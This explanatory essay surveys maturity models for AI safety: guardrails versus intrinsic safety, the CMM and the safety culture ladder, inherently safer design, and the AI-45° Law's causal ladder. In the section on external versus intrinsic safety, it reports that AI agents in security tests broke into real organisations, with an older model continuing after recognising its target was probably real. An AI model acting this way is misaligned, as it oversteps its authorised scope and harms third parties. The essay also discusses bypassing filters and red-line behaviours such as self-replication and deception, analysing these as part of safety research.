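# Maturity models for AI safety: from external guardrails to intrinsically safe systems

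## What a maturity model is and what makes safety external or intrinsic

A maturity model is a set of ordered levels, with criteria for each, that people use to judge how developed something is and what should come next. Maturity models come from management, where a model for rating software teams made them popular in the early 1990s. *Understanding the Main Phases of Developing a Maturity Assessment Model* (de Bruin, Rosemann and colleagues, 2005) put the number of such models at more than 150. AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, now has several of its own. Some of them describe a path from safeguards placed around a finished system to systems whose safety comes from their own design.

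A maturity model is attractive for AI safety because the field's methods have no common unit. They include a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, a training run that makes a model refuse to give them, and a proof that a piece of control software never issues a forbidden command. A list of these methods gives little help to a regulator who must decide whether a system is safe enough, or to a laboratory deciding where to put next year's researchers. Ordered levels would show both of them where a system stands and what further progress would look like, provided the levels are trustworthy.

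### How people build and use one

Every maturity model needs an object to rate, a sequence of levels, criteria for each level, and a method for checking them. De Bruin and colleagues illustrate this with a model of how companies share what their staff know. Its six levels run from 0, where the company discourages sharing, to 5, where it regularly reviews and improves its methods. Level 3 requires, among other things, tools for sharing and rewards that encourage it. In general, an organisation may check the criteria itself, with or without outside help, or certified assessors may check them.

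The criteria are the most important part of a maturity model. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger (2011), in *What Makes a Useful Maturity Model?*, ask that they be "intersubjectively verifiable", meaning roughly that two assessors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. "The developer takes safety seriously" fails that test, while "An outside team attacked the filter before release, and the developer published the success rate" comes much closer. The object being rated also needs to be defined carefully, because maturity models in AI safety may rate a system, the organisation behind it or a research method, and a good rating for one does not guarantee a good rating for another. For example, a well-organised company can release a dangerous system.

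A maturity model can describe a present state, prescribe the next step, or compare cases. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger treat prescription as more demanding than description because it also needs improvement measures for each level and a rule for choosing among them. Comparison requires ratings from many organisations, which no designer can supply alone. De Bruin and colleagues warn that, even with such ratings, the same level in two industries may not bring the same benefit. A description can easily be mistaken for a prescription. A property shared by all the best laboratories may not be the one a weak laboratory should acquire next.

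There are two ways to arrive at the levels. Working top-down, designers first define the levels and then look for criteria that fit them. De Bruin and colleagues recommend this where a field has little evidence about what maturity consists of. Working bottom-up, designers first collect items and then group them into levels. Lahrmann, Marx and colleagues (2011), in *Inductive Design of Maturity Models*, do this with the Rasch algorithm, a tool from educational testing, followed by cluster analysis. The Rasch model gives each organisation an ability *a* and each practice a difficulty *d*, and takes the probability that the organisation has the practice to be

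P = e^(a − d) / (1 + e^(a − d)).

The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty and about 88 per cent when ability exceeds difficulty by 2. Fitting the formula to survey answers gives a difficulty for every practice, and cluster analysis then groups practices of similar difficulty into levels. These levels are based on data, but the data show which practices are rare among the organisations surveyed, and a practice can be rare because it is expensive or out of fashion. The method also needs many cases, and there are none for a level of AI safety that no existing system has reached, so the upper levels of any such model have to be defined from the top down.

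A single overall level can hide a developer's strengths and weaknesses. A developer with excellent filters and poor alignment training might get the same middling rating as one with the opposite profile. De Bruin and colleagues suggest rating each area separately. Maturity models can involve many indicators. In *When One Size Does Not Fit All*, Sprengel and Ulrich gathered 977 indicators from 47 studies of digital maturity models and sorted them into nine main dimensions.

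### What a ladder claims

Some maturity models are ladders, whose designers claim that the levels must come in order, each building on the one below. This is a much stronger claim than presenting the levels as a checklist. A checklist of five items allows 32 combinations of ticks, but a ladder with the same items, one per rung, allows only six: none, the lowest, the lowest two, and so on up to all five. Any other combination in a real case is evidence against the claimed order.

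Three assumptions produce that result. The levels are ordered by maturity. They are cumulative, so anything that has reached level 3 still meets the requirements of level 2. And nobody can skip a level, because each one supplies something the next one needs. SEI's *Capability Maturity Model* (1993), the software model that made the form popular, defends all three assumptions but allows that an organisation may benefit from individual practices that belong to a higher level.

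Levels can be ordered without these assumptions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use to match the strictness of safety measures to the size of a risk. A machine that poses little risk belongs at a low level and has no reason to move up, and different combinations of measures can satisfy the same level. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger report that critics of maturity models have long argued that several routes to the same goal may be equally good. This objection applies specifically to levels meant to be climbed in order, and data on real cases could settle it.

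### Three questions inside one contrast

A guardrail is a safeguard outside the model, such as a filter or monitor, that checks or blocks what goes in or comes out. Intrinsic safety comes from the system's own design or learned behaviour. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, similarly defines "intrinsic security" by the properties a model has before anyone considers external safeguards. The contrast between external and intrinsic combines three differences, namely where a safeguard sits, when somebody adds it, and what supports the belief that it works. The slogans "Make AI Safe" and "Make Safe AI" treat these as a single scale.

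Whether a safeguard counts as external or internal depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, call this boundary relative because a filter is external to the model it checks but internal to the product that contains both. The location of a safeguard matters most when an outer layer fails. Lu and Bengio describe security tests of agents (AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions) built on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the public internet, and the agents broke into three real organisations. An older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real. In a separate incident, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. The network barrier was missing both times, so the different outcomes were probably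 due to the models.

Intrinsic safety is not necessarily stronger than external safety. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that external strategies become less effective as a system grows more intelligent and fail altogether once it surpasses humanity's collective intelligence. The declining curve that accompanies the argument is only illustrative, and even if external strategies do weaken, internal ones may also fail. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation of AI agents, includes tasks with no attacker and no malicious input, where failures come from the models themselves. The best of the twelve models on these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, still produced unsafe outcomes in 20.0 per cent of cases, and the worst, GLM-4.7-Flash, in 61.8 per cent.

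Safeguards also differ in when developers add them. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then shape its behaviour with further training, then surround it with filters. If they add a safeguard late, the model exists for a time without it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a company can use the model internally during that time, and that it has less incentive to invest in safeguards for internal use than for a public release.

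Tests and proofs can both support a safety claim, but a test checks only a sample of a system's behaviour, while a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how traditional safety engineering uses both on a design that then stays largely fixed until the next change or certification. Many AI products depend on a model that its supplier can update without the product owner's control, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets a stated requirement, has seen little use in production AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

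Here is how four safeguards come out on the three questions.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | When developers add it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Outside the model | After the model exists | Tests |
| Training with human feedback | Inside the model | After basic training, usually before release | Tests |
| System without goals of its own | Inside, in the training objective | From the start | Reasoning about incentives, and tests |
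| Formally verified controller | Inside if it is the whole system, outside if it overrides another | Before operation | Proof, under stated assumptions |

An output filter is often a second, smaller model. It reads a draft answer, estimates how likely the answer is to be harmful, and blocks it if the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. The filter does not change the main model, so anyone who obtains that model without the filter gets its unfiltered answers.

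Training with human feedback is a common form of alignment training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour towards human intentions. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a scoring model to predict those choices, then use its scores in reinforcement learning to make high-scoring behaviour more likely in the main model. This changes the main model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so any copy of the weights includes the change. This example is the hardest to classify as external or intrinsic, because the safeguard is inside the model but was added after its initial training.

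Lu and Bengio propose the Predictor, a system without goals of its own, as the centre of a design called Scientist AI. Its training rewards accurate estimates of what the evidence supports, regardless of their effects on the world, so the Predictor should have no incentive to manipulate anyone. This argument concerns incentives during training, and whether it holds for the trained network still needs to be checked. Lu and Bengio would also use the Predictor to vet actions proposed by another system, in which case it would be an external guardrail for that system.

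The software that runs a lift could be a formally verified controller. Engineers write a safety specification, which states precisely what counts as safe ("the doors never open while the car is moving"), and a world model, which predicts what each command would cause. They then prove that no command the software can issue leads to a violation. The proof doesn't account for worn cables if the world model leaves them out. Engineers can also put a small verified controller around a large unverified neural network to override dangerous commands. The proof then supports an external safeguard.

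If each question had only two answers, there would be eight combinations, and purely external and purely intrinsic safety would be two of them. The filter is an example of the first and the lift controller of the second. Current practice with large models mostly mixes the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and monitors, and that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

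### Removing the hazard

Chemical engineers had a version of this argument half a century ago. In 1974, temporary piping failed at a plant in Flixborough, England. Forty tons of hot cyclohexane vapour escaped and exploded, killing 28 people, according to NSPE, an American society of engineers. The usual approach to such dangers was to add procedures, interlocks and emergency plans. In a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI asked whether plants needed such large stocks of dangerous material. Kletz first called his approach "intrinsically safer". The adjective later became "inherently" to avoid confusion with a term for certain electrical equipment, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012).

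AIChE groups the methods of inherently safer design into four types: substituting a less hazardous material, minimising the quantity, moderating the conditions, and simplifying the plant. Another AIChE article gives the simpler example of people building a village on high ground so that they need no dikes.

In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz counts only a non-flammable material as inherently safe from fire, because it removes the possibility of fire. A water spray is active protection, because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive protection, which doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. By this standard, alignment training resembles insulation, because it works without being activated but later training can remove it. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*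 (2026) calls for safeguards that survive the modification of openly released models.

The AI equivalent of the non-flammable material is less clear. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, linked inherently safe design to predictive models that people can interpret and that rest on causal relationships. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adds that explaining an opaque model afterwards does not qualify, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. For large language models, the nearest equivalent may be to keep dangerous material out of the training data, another priority of the Singapore Consensus, because a model that never learned how to make a pathogen cannot reveal the method. But a capability is harder to measure than the liquid in a tank. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether unsafe capabilities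 can emerge from data that the filters passed as benign, and notes that developers may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run.

Kletz never promised absolute safety, and AIChE calls a process inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Removing one hazard may introduce another. Some hazards cannot be removed at all. Petrol, for example, is useful because it is flammable, which also makes it dangerous. Knowledge of computer security is probably similar, since a model that can find flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit.

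Workplace safety has a ranking based on the same preference. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) puts eliminating the hazard first, followed by substitution, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and job rotation, and finally personal protective equipment. The upper measures are more effective because they depend less on people doing the right thing every day. They can also be the hardest to fit into an existing process and the cheapest to adopt while the process is still being designed, so NIOSH tells employers to work from the top down.

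A maturity model that starts with guardrails and ends with intrinsic safety ranks its measures in much the same way but asks developers to adopt them in the opposite order, so elimination, which NIOSH would have a designer consider first, comes last. The expectation that each level adds to the ones below it also fits awkwardly. A plant that has replaced a flammable solvent with water no longer needs fire protection for the solvent, and its engineers did not have to install any before making the change. Because every process has several hazards, there is a case for keeping guardrails alongside intrinsic safety, and AIChE does recommend using all the kinds of protection together. To justify making guardrails a stage on the way to intrinsic safety, though, the model's designers would have to show that work on filters and alignment training gives developers something they need before they can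 build the safer system.

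## The Capability Maturity Model and the safety culture ladder

Two ladders from other fields have been used for decades. The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) rates organisations that write software, and the safety culture ladder rates companies whose work can injure people. Researchers have compared CMM levels with the cost and quality of projects, so the CMM's history gives some idea of what evidence for a ladder looks like. The safety culture ladder's subject is closer to AI safety, but there is much less evidence for it.

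### A rating for contractors

In the 1980s, several US military software projects went over budget and finished far later than planned, if at all. The Department of Defense wanted a way to assess contractors before hiring them, and the US Air Force paid for a study at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the department funds. Work on the Capability Maturity Model began there in 1986, when Watts Humphrey arrived from IBM. Humphrey built on a grid that Philip Crosby, a writer on quality management, had published in 1979. *Maturity Models and Safety Culture* (Goncalves Filho and Waterson, 2018) describes the grid's five stages, which run from "uncertainty" to "certainty".

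The CMM also has five levels. At level 1, Initial, work is ad hoc and success depends on individual effort. Level 2, Repeatable, requires basic project management, with enough tracking of cost and schedule to repeat an earlier success on a similar project. At level 3, Defined, the organisation has a documented standard process for engineering as well as management, and every project uses an approved version of it. Level 4, Managed, adds detailed measurements of the process and the product. At level 5, Optimising, the organisation uses those measurements and trials of new techniques to keep improving the process.

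A team that has promised radar software by March could meet the date at any of these levels. At level 1, it might succeed because one good programmer worked every weekend. At level 2, the managers might have seen the schedule slipping in November and negotiated a smaller first release. At level 4, they would have had figures from earlier projects to help them set the date, and might have chosen a different one.

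SEI argues for this order on the grounds that each level supports the next. If managers cannot yet control a schedule, a newly defined engineering process tends to break down when the first deadline approaches. Measurements from ten projects mean little if each team works differently.

A team under an authorised lead assessor examines how the organisation works and assigns it a level. Every level above the first has its own key process areas, such as requirements management or training, and every area has goals. An organisation reaches level 3 only if it meets the goals of all the areas at levels 2 and 3, so one weak area can keep it at a lower level. The rating covers the unit the team examined, which may be a single division of a large company.

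Organisations were soon using several such models at once and paying separately for training and appraisals in each. In response, SEI replaced the CMM with Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) in the 2000s. Version 1.3, from 2010, had 17 core process areas, with seven at level 2, six at level 3 and two each at levels 4 and 5. Organisations could take the staged route and receive one overall level, or the continuous route, in which appraisers rated each process area separately. The continuous route used much the same practices but had no fixed order, so an organisation could work first on whatever its business needed most. Version 2.0, from 2018, merged the two routes, although an appraisal can still produce either an overall level or separate ratings for each area.

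### Whether higher levels brought better software

SEI expected predictability and control to improve as an organisation moved up the maturity levels, and described the early evidence for this as supportive but not rigorous. Most of it consisted of case studies, as Herbsleb and Goldenson (1996) noted in *A systematic survey of CMM experience and results*, and companies seldom write case studies of their failures. They surveyed a wider range of organisations that had used the CMM to improve their work, and found that higher maturity went with better performance. SEI's survey work linked maturity to product quality and to meeting schedules, and also found that improvement often took longer and cost more than organisations had expected. This was better evidence than the case studies, but it still relied on people's opinions of their own organisations. People who have spent years on an improvement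 programme may judge it generously, and the survey came from SEI, which owned the model.

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, looked at 30 software products from one large IT firm. They wanted to settle a dispute about whether careful procedures pay for themselves. Following procedures takes work, but it may also prevent defects that would take more work to repair later. If *E* is development effort, *M* is maturity and *Q* is product quality, the net effect of maturity on effort is

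dE/dM = ∂E/∂M + (∂E/∂Q)(dQ/dM).

The first term is the effort the procedures directly add. The second is the effort saved because maturity raises quality, which reduces rework. Harter and colleagues found both effects, and the saving was larger than the added effort. Cycle time, the time taken to develop a product, also fell on balance.

Studying one firm removes many differences between companies that could distort the comparison. But within a firm, maturity usually rises over time along with the programmers' experience and the quality of their tools, so the effects are hard to separate. Harter and Slaughter used records covering 12 years of products from one company's systems integration division. Records are better than recollections, but experience and tools have more time to change over a longer period.

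In *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort*, Clark (2000) used a sample of 161 projects to try to separate the effect of maturity from that of other improvements made at the same time. Clark concluded that moving up one level can reduce development effort by 4 to 11 per cent. If the same percentage applied at all four steps, moving from level 1 to level 5 would reduce effort by 15 to 37 per cent. That would be worthwhile, though perhaps modest given that the move can take years.

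SEI later collected results from 60 organisations that used CMMI, and the median improvements ranged from 14 per cent for customer satisfaction to 62 per cent for productivity. These figures come from organisations that had improvements to measure and were willing to report them. An organisation that gave up halfway would be unlikely to send in figures, so the medians do not show the average result of adopting CMMI.

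The top of the ladder is especially hard to study. Agrawal and Chari examined 37 projects from four organisations, all rated at level 5, and found that most factors previously thought to affect effort, quality and cycle time had less influence there. This fits the idea that mature processes make results more predictable. But the study included no lower-level projects, so the comparison relies on earlier studies of other projects, which used different measurements.

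Selection bias affects nearly all of this research. Organisations choose whether to seek an appraisal, and those with money and competent managers are probably more likely to seek one and would probably deliver better software without it. Size is another confounder. In one SEI profile of appraised organisations, 70.5 per cent of those with fewer than 25 employees were at level 2, while 52.8 per cent of those with 1,001 to 2,000 employees were at level 5. A simple comparison of the two levels would therefore largely compare small organisations with big ones. Clark's attempt to isolate the effect of maturity addresses some of this, but nobody assigned organisations to levels at random.

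On balance, the studies make it fairly likely that the practices in the CMM help, at least in the kinds of organisation that adopt it. They provide much weaker evidence that the order of the practices matters. If every practice helped a little on its own, organisations with more practices would perform better and also hold higher levels, even if they could have adopted the practices in any order. Testing whether the order matters would require organisations that had skipped earlier practices. These can't be identified from their overall levels, because a company with excellent level 4 measurements and a gap at level 2 receives level 1. The gap would show only in the results for each process area.

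### Objections from software companies

James Bach, a process specialist who had worked at Borland, then a leading maker of packaged software, made a well-known attack on the CMM in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994). He argued that the model had no formal theory behind it, only the experience of knowledgeable people, and that a rival model from other knowledgeable people would deserve equal trust. Defenders answered that the CMM applied established principles of quality management to software, and that its results mattered more than whether academics would call it a theory. That is a reasonable answer to the charge about theory, but it makes the case for the CMM depend entirely on its results.

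Bach's main evidence was a group of companies that were doing well although the model implied they should not be. Borland, Microsoft, Apple and Lotus rarely managed their requirements documents as formally as level 2 demands, so they would probably have rated at level 1. A government auditor told Bach that IBM scored high, yet IBM had mishandled a large project for the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Bach, SEI held that innovation was outside the model's scope and that the CMM gave innovators a framework to work in.

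These examples have a selection problem too, because Bach named firms that had survived and did not count the level 1 firms that had failed. A maker of packaged software can also postpone a release or drop a feature, whereas a customer such as the Air Force, waiting for an aircraft's control system, wants the agreed functions on the agreed date. Microsoft's success therefore counts against the CMM as a general account of how software organisations succeed, which is the wider use Bach was attacking, but it does not show that a defence contractor would do well at level 1. Bach left open whether the model suited its original purpose of evaluating contractors.

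Bach's complaint about the order of the practices is harder to answer. He asked why training was not a level 1 practice, when beginners need it most, and why preventing defects had to wait for level 5, when teams at Borland already reviewed finished projects to improve the next one. In his view, most of the practices could be useful at level 1, depending on the organisation. In a 1999 postscript, he called the CMM "useful and benign" as a list of issues but criticised the philosophy built on it, including its ordered levels. SEI had already made some allowance for using higher-level practices early, and the continuous version of CMMI went further.

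### Pursuing the certificate

Once contracts depend on a rating, contractors have a reason to seek it whether or not they want better software. *From Anarchy to Optimizing* reported that government and private buyers had begun asking suppliers for their SEI level, and predicted that companies might soon refuse to buy from suppliers without a high one. Many US government contracts later required CMMI.

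Bach called the result "level envy": the organisation aims to reach the next level instead of improving its work. The model's structure makes this easy because appraisers look for evidence that people follow certain practices, and a company can produce such evidence by writing procedures that its best engineers quietly work around. Bach described this split between a simplified public process and a richer private one. Royce, who describes himself in *CMM vs. CMMI* as a supporter of the spirit of the original model, also thought that organisations had misused and misinterpreted it too often. A parody, the Capability Immaturity Model, has levels that go down from 0, including a level −1 at which staff follow their procedures rigorously and any working product is incidental.

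SEI recognised the problem, as Bach acknowledged. Later versions of CMMI put more stress on performance and on practices becoming habits, and follow-up appraisals check that an organisation still does what earned it the rating. These measures make a purely ceremonial process harder to keep up, but the buyer's incentive remains, and appraisers still examine practices rather than the finished software. It is difficult to say how common certificate-chasing was, because Bach and Royce wrote from experience and neither counted cases.

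### Stages without a mechanism

Staged models in computing predate the CMM. In 1973 Richard Nolan proposed that organisations go through four stages in their use of computers. They introduce computers slowly, rapidly increase spending, impose tight controls, and finally reach a balance in which costs level off. Nolan derived the stages from the computing budgets of three firms, which seemed to follow an S-shaped curve. By 1979 the model had six stages and Nolan was calling it an empirically supported theory.

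King and Kraemer (1984), in *Evolution and organizational information systems*, reviewed each version of Nolan's model. The early versions predicted that spending would level off, but it kept growing. Nolan attributed the failure to new technology and added two stages, which King and Kraemer considered a rewriting of the premises to fit a changed conclusion. A study of 273 organisations did not find the more formal data management that Nolan expected in mature departments. King and Kraemer's own study of 56 cities in ten countries found that the cities with the most "mature" computing policies also had the worst problems with computing. They acknowledged that these cities might have adopted the right policies but not yet made them work.

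Some evidence supported Nolan's model. Mahmood and Becker (1985), in *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems*, found a significant relationship between Nolan's measures of maturity and users' satisfaction with their systems, although each measure was a weak predictor on its own. But *A Critique of the Stage Hypothesis*, which brought together seven empirical studies, concluded that they cast considerable doubt on the model as an explanation of how computing grows.

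King and Kraemer attributed the problem to the kind of theory Nolan had proposed. They distinguished "evolutionist" theories, which specify a direction of change and a final state, from "evolutionary" theories, which specify a mechanism that produces each change without specifying where the changes lead. Nolan's model was evolutionist. Its final state was called Maturity, but it didn't explain how a particular organisation would acquire the knowledge to move from one stage to the next. It could therefore describe the past quite well but was a poor guide to what any one organisation would do. King and Kraemer still valued it as a way of organising the subject.

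The criticism applies only partly to the CMM. Nolan was predicting what organisations would do, but SEI was making recommendations, which are not refuted if most organisations ignore them. SEI also gave a plausible reason for each step, but these reasons are causal claims, and a correlation between level and performance does not test them.

### From pathological to generative

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, nuclear safety experts began to use the term "safety culture", which means roughly the shared assumptions and values that guide how people in an organisation deal with danger. In 1993 the sociologist Ron Westrum distinguished three types of organisation by how information moves through them. In pathological organisations people hoard information, in bureaucratic ones it stays within departments, and in generative ones it reaches whoever needs it. In 2001 Patrick Hudson turned these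 three types into a five-level ladder by adding a reactive and a proactive level and renaming the bureaucratic one "calculative".

The table's middle column follows the descriptions of Hudson's levels in *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health* by Curti, Gallo and colleagues (2025). The last column gives an invented example in which a worker reports a loose handrail.

| Level | How the company treats safety | What happens to the handrail |
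|---|---|---|
| Pathological | It invests as little as possible and hardly discusses the subject | The supervisor tells the worker to get on with the job |
| Reactive | It makes improvements after incidents | The company repairs the rail once somebody has fallen |
| Calculative | It runs formal systems, with audits and incident reports | The report enters a database and waits its turn |
| Proactive | It tries to anticipate problems and prevent them | Maintenance repairs the rail and checks all the others |
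| Generative | Safety is part of all operations and workers are fully engaged | The worker closes the stairs, and the designers find out why the rail came loose |

Many other maturity models are related to Hudson's ladder. Of the 41 publications from 2000 to 2017 that Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed, 28 used levels derived from Westrum's types and six used levels derived from the CMM. The CMM had spread widely by then, and RSSB, a British rail safety body, mentions versions for project management, human resources and safety. Assessors usually place a company by questionnaire, by interview, or in a workshop where staff pick from a grid the description that sounds most like their workplace.

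The reviews offer little evidence on whether companies higher on the ladder have fewer accidents. Goncalves Filho and Waterson classed 33 of the 41 publications as developing a model and only two as validating one. They found no check of reliability (whether the instrument gives consistent results) or validity (whether it measures what it should) in 18 of the 41. Researchers who did check validity asked, for instance, whether employees recognised their workplace in the descriptions, or whether the results agreed with another survey. Only one publication reported all four kinds of validity that the reviewers looked for, and none of the four requires comparing a company's level with its later accidents.

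Newer work has not closed the gap. Curti and colleagues reviewed 17 further studies, 12 of which introduced a new or adapted model. Developers had tested the reliability of five models, and only two models had been validated. Most of the models scored leadership, communication and training more often than accident statistics. One Polish model for the energy industry included the fatal accident rate and injuries in its score. That makes the score more informative about the past, but it means the same accidents can't be used as an independent test of the score.

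Accidents are hard to count, which may explain some of this. Major accidents are so rare that a dangerous plant can go years without one. Counts of minor accidents depend on reporting, and companies at the calculative level encourage people to report, so a company that moves up from the pathological level may record more incidents while becoming safer. A good study would follow many companies for years and use outcomes that are hard to hide, such as deaths. Andrew Hale, a safety researcher whom Goncalves Filho and Waterson quote, called in 2006 for research that followed companies over time, and said that "we know little or nothing" about whether a company can climb the scale. He also wondered whether it would be enough for most companies to reach the calculative level.

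There is also reason to doubt the measurements. Goncalves Filho and Waterson describe how Stian Antonsen compared two accounts of the safety culture on the same Norwegian oil and gas platform, one from a survey and one from qualitative research. The accounts differed dramatically, and Antonsen came to doubt that such assessments could predict anything. Cooper (2016), in *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct*, found that the many competing definitions of safety culture were confusing both researchers and industry. Two assessors who define the term differently are unlikely to agree on a level.

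Goncalves Filho and Waterson object to these models for the same reason King and Kraemer objected to Nolan's. The levels imply that something drives a company upwards, but few of the publications named a theory of what that is. The picture of steady ascent also leaves out that employees' attitudes can soon get worse again, and companies that compare their levels in league tables have a motive to manipulate them. Goncalves Filho and Waterson still consider the ladder useful and recommend combining it with other methods. Staff may learn from arguing about which description fits their plant, even if the resulting number is unreliable. This is a good reason to hold the workshop, but it doesn't justify a regulator relying on the number.

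### Rating the organisation or the product

Both ladders rate organisations and their practices. Appraisers can give a CMM level 5 rating without testing the software for defects, and a company can have a generative culture and still operate a process that is dangerous by nature. Harter and colleagues could study whether maturity improved software because they measured the quality of each product separately. Using an AI developer's maturity as evidence about its models would likewise require separate measurements of maturity and model quality, across enough developers and models to compare. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a sample like Clark's 161 projects would be hard to assemble.

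The link between process and product may also be weaker for AI. Programmers write conventional software line by line, and a team can often trace a defect to the step that let it through. Much of a large model's behaviour comes from training, not from code that someone wrote, so a developer could follow every documented procedure and still not know what the model will do in untested situations. The CMM's results also offer no direct support for ladders whose levels describe AI systems themselves, from filtered to formally verified, because those results concern how well a team works, not how safe a design is.

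## The AI-45° Law and its causal ladder

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a maturity model whose levels describe AI systems themselves. It is a position paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, with arguments and definitions but no experiments. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper proposes a rule for how fast safety should improve, a three-layer classification of safety methods, and five levels of trustworthiness, each building on the one before.

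### The line and its warning zones

Yang and colleagues begin by criticizing the current practice of building a model, looking for its vulnerabilities and then patching them. A patch for one kind of system often doesn't fit another. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, reveals particular flaws but not the full range. Guardrails often make a system less flexible and less useful. They call the result "crippled AI", meaning AI that is powerful but fragile.

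Yang and colleagues' remedy is the AI-45° Law, which, despite its name, is a norm that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, such progress traces a line at 45 degrees. They think development currently runs far below that line. They allow some departure from it within "a defined range", but give no figures.

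The law makes more sense as a minimum for safety at each level of capability than as a line every system should sit on. A pocket calculator, which is very safe and not very capable, lies above the line, and nobody would want to make it less safe. A developer below the minimum could return to it by improving safety or by holding capability back, and the law doesn't favour either option.

Yang and colleagues add red and yellow warning lines below the 45° line. The red lines mark outcomes that could be catastrophic and irreversible. They come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, and cover AI systems that replicate or improve themselves, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive people. The yellow line is an early warning. A model with capabilities below it needs only basic testing, while a more capable one needs stricter safeguards.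 On this description, a very capable system could sit on the 45° line and still cross the yellow one, so the early warning does not depend on the law.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) later applied the warning lines to 18 models, testing them in seven areas of risk and sorting them into zones. Green allows routine use with monitoring, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled use, and red means suspending development or deployment. As of July 2025, no model was in a red zone, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. They set the lines separately for each risk by asking where a model would operate, who or what might cause harm,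 and which capability would make it possible, rather than by using an angle.

### Three layers borrowed from causation

The three-layer classification is called the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. Its structure comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which sorts questions into three rungs. The first, association, concerns which things tend to occur together. A falling barometer needle, for example, is a sign that a storm is likely. The second, intervention, concerns what happens when somebody changes something. Pushing the needle down by hand does not bring a storm. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether last night's storm would have damaged the roof if the owner had repaired it beforehand.

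| Layer | Pearl's rung | Typical question | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Association | What is it? | Supervised fine-tuning, machine unlearning |
| Intervenable | Intervention | What will happen if we change X? | Training on feedback, controllable generation, mechanistic interpretability, adversarial training |
| Reflectable | Counterfactual | What would have happened after a different choice? | Value reflection, world models, counterfactual interpretability |

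In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate example answers that reflect human values. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data, such as personal records, from a model already trained on them. Yang and colleagues group both methods under association because each works by fitting patterns in data.

At the intervenable layer, people or other programs act on the model and observe the result. They may score its answers and use the scores in reinforcement learning, or train it on attacks so that it learns to resist them. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers change a model's internal features or weights and see how its behaviour changes. At this layer, Yang and colleagues also want models whose reasoning an operator can trace step by step and correct as it runs. They acknowledge that the opacity of most existing models makes this extremely hard.

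The reflectable layer moves some of the checking into the system. A model would examine its own decisions as it reasons, use a world model to predict the effects of each available action, and revise its understanding of human values. Several models could also check one another. Counterfactual interpretability would help people find out what caused a given decision.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish "endogenous" trustworthiness, which comes from safety technology inside the system, from "exogenous" trustworthiness, which comes from mechanisms outside it. These correspond closely to intrinsic safety and guardrails. Both are dimensions of the whole framework rather than successive rungs, which avoids the awkward claim that a developer must work on filters before building a safer system.

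### Whether the causal order carries over

Pearl's rungs have a mathematical order. In his notation, P(storm | needle low) is the probability of a storm given that we see a low barometer needle, and P(storm | do(needle low)) is the probability given that we force the needle down. Two theories can give the same value for the first and different values for the second, so no amount of observation will tell them apart. For example, one theory could be that air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, and the other that the needle itself causes storms.

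There is a similar gap between the second and third rungs. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure some patients and harm an equal number, and we can't tell which from the trial. Each rung thus requires information that can't be obtained from the rungs below it.

This order applies to safety methods only if each layer depends on the one beneath it. In some cases it does. For example, developers usually begin training on human feedback with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. But researchers can alter the neurons of a model that nobody has fine-tuned, and engineers who formally verify a lift controller write a world model, a top-layer method, for software that has had no alignment training.

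Some methods would also fit a different layer at least as well. Machine unlearning is on the bottom layer, but its aim is counterfactual, because developers want the model they would have had without training on certain data. Controllable generation is on the intervention layer, but it includes simply asking a model to write in the style of Shakespeare.

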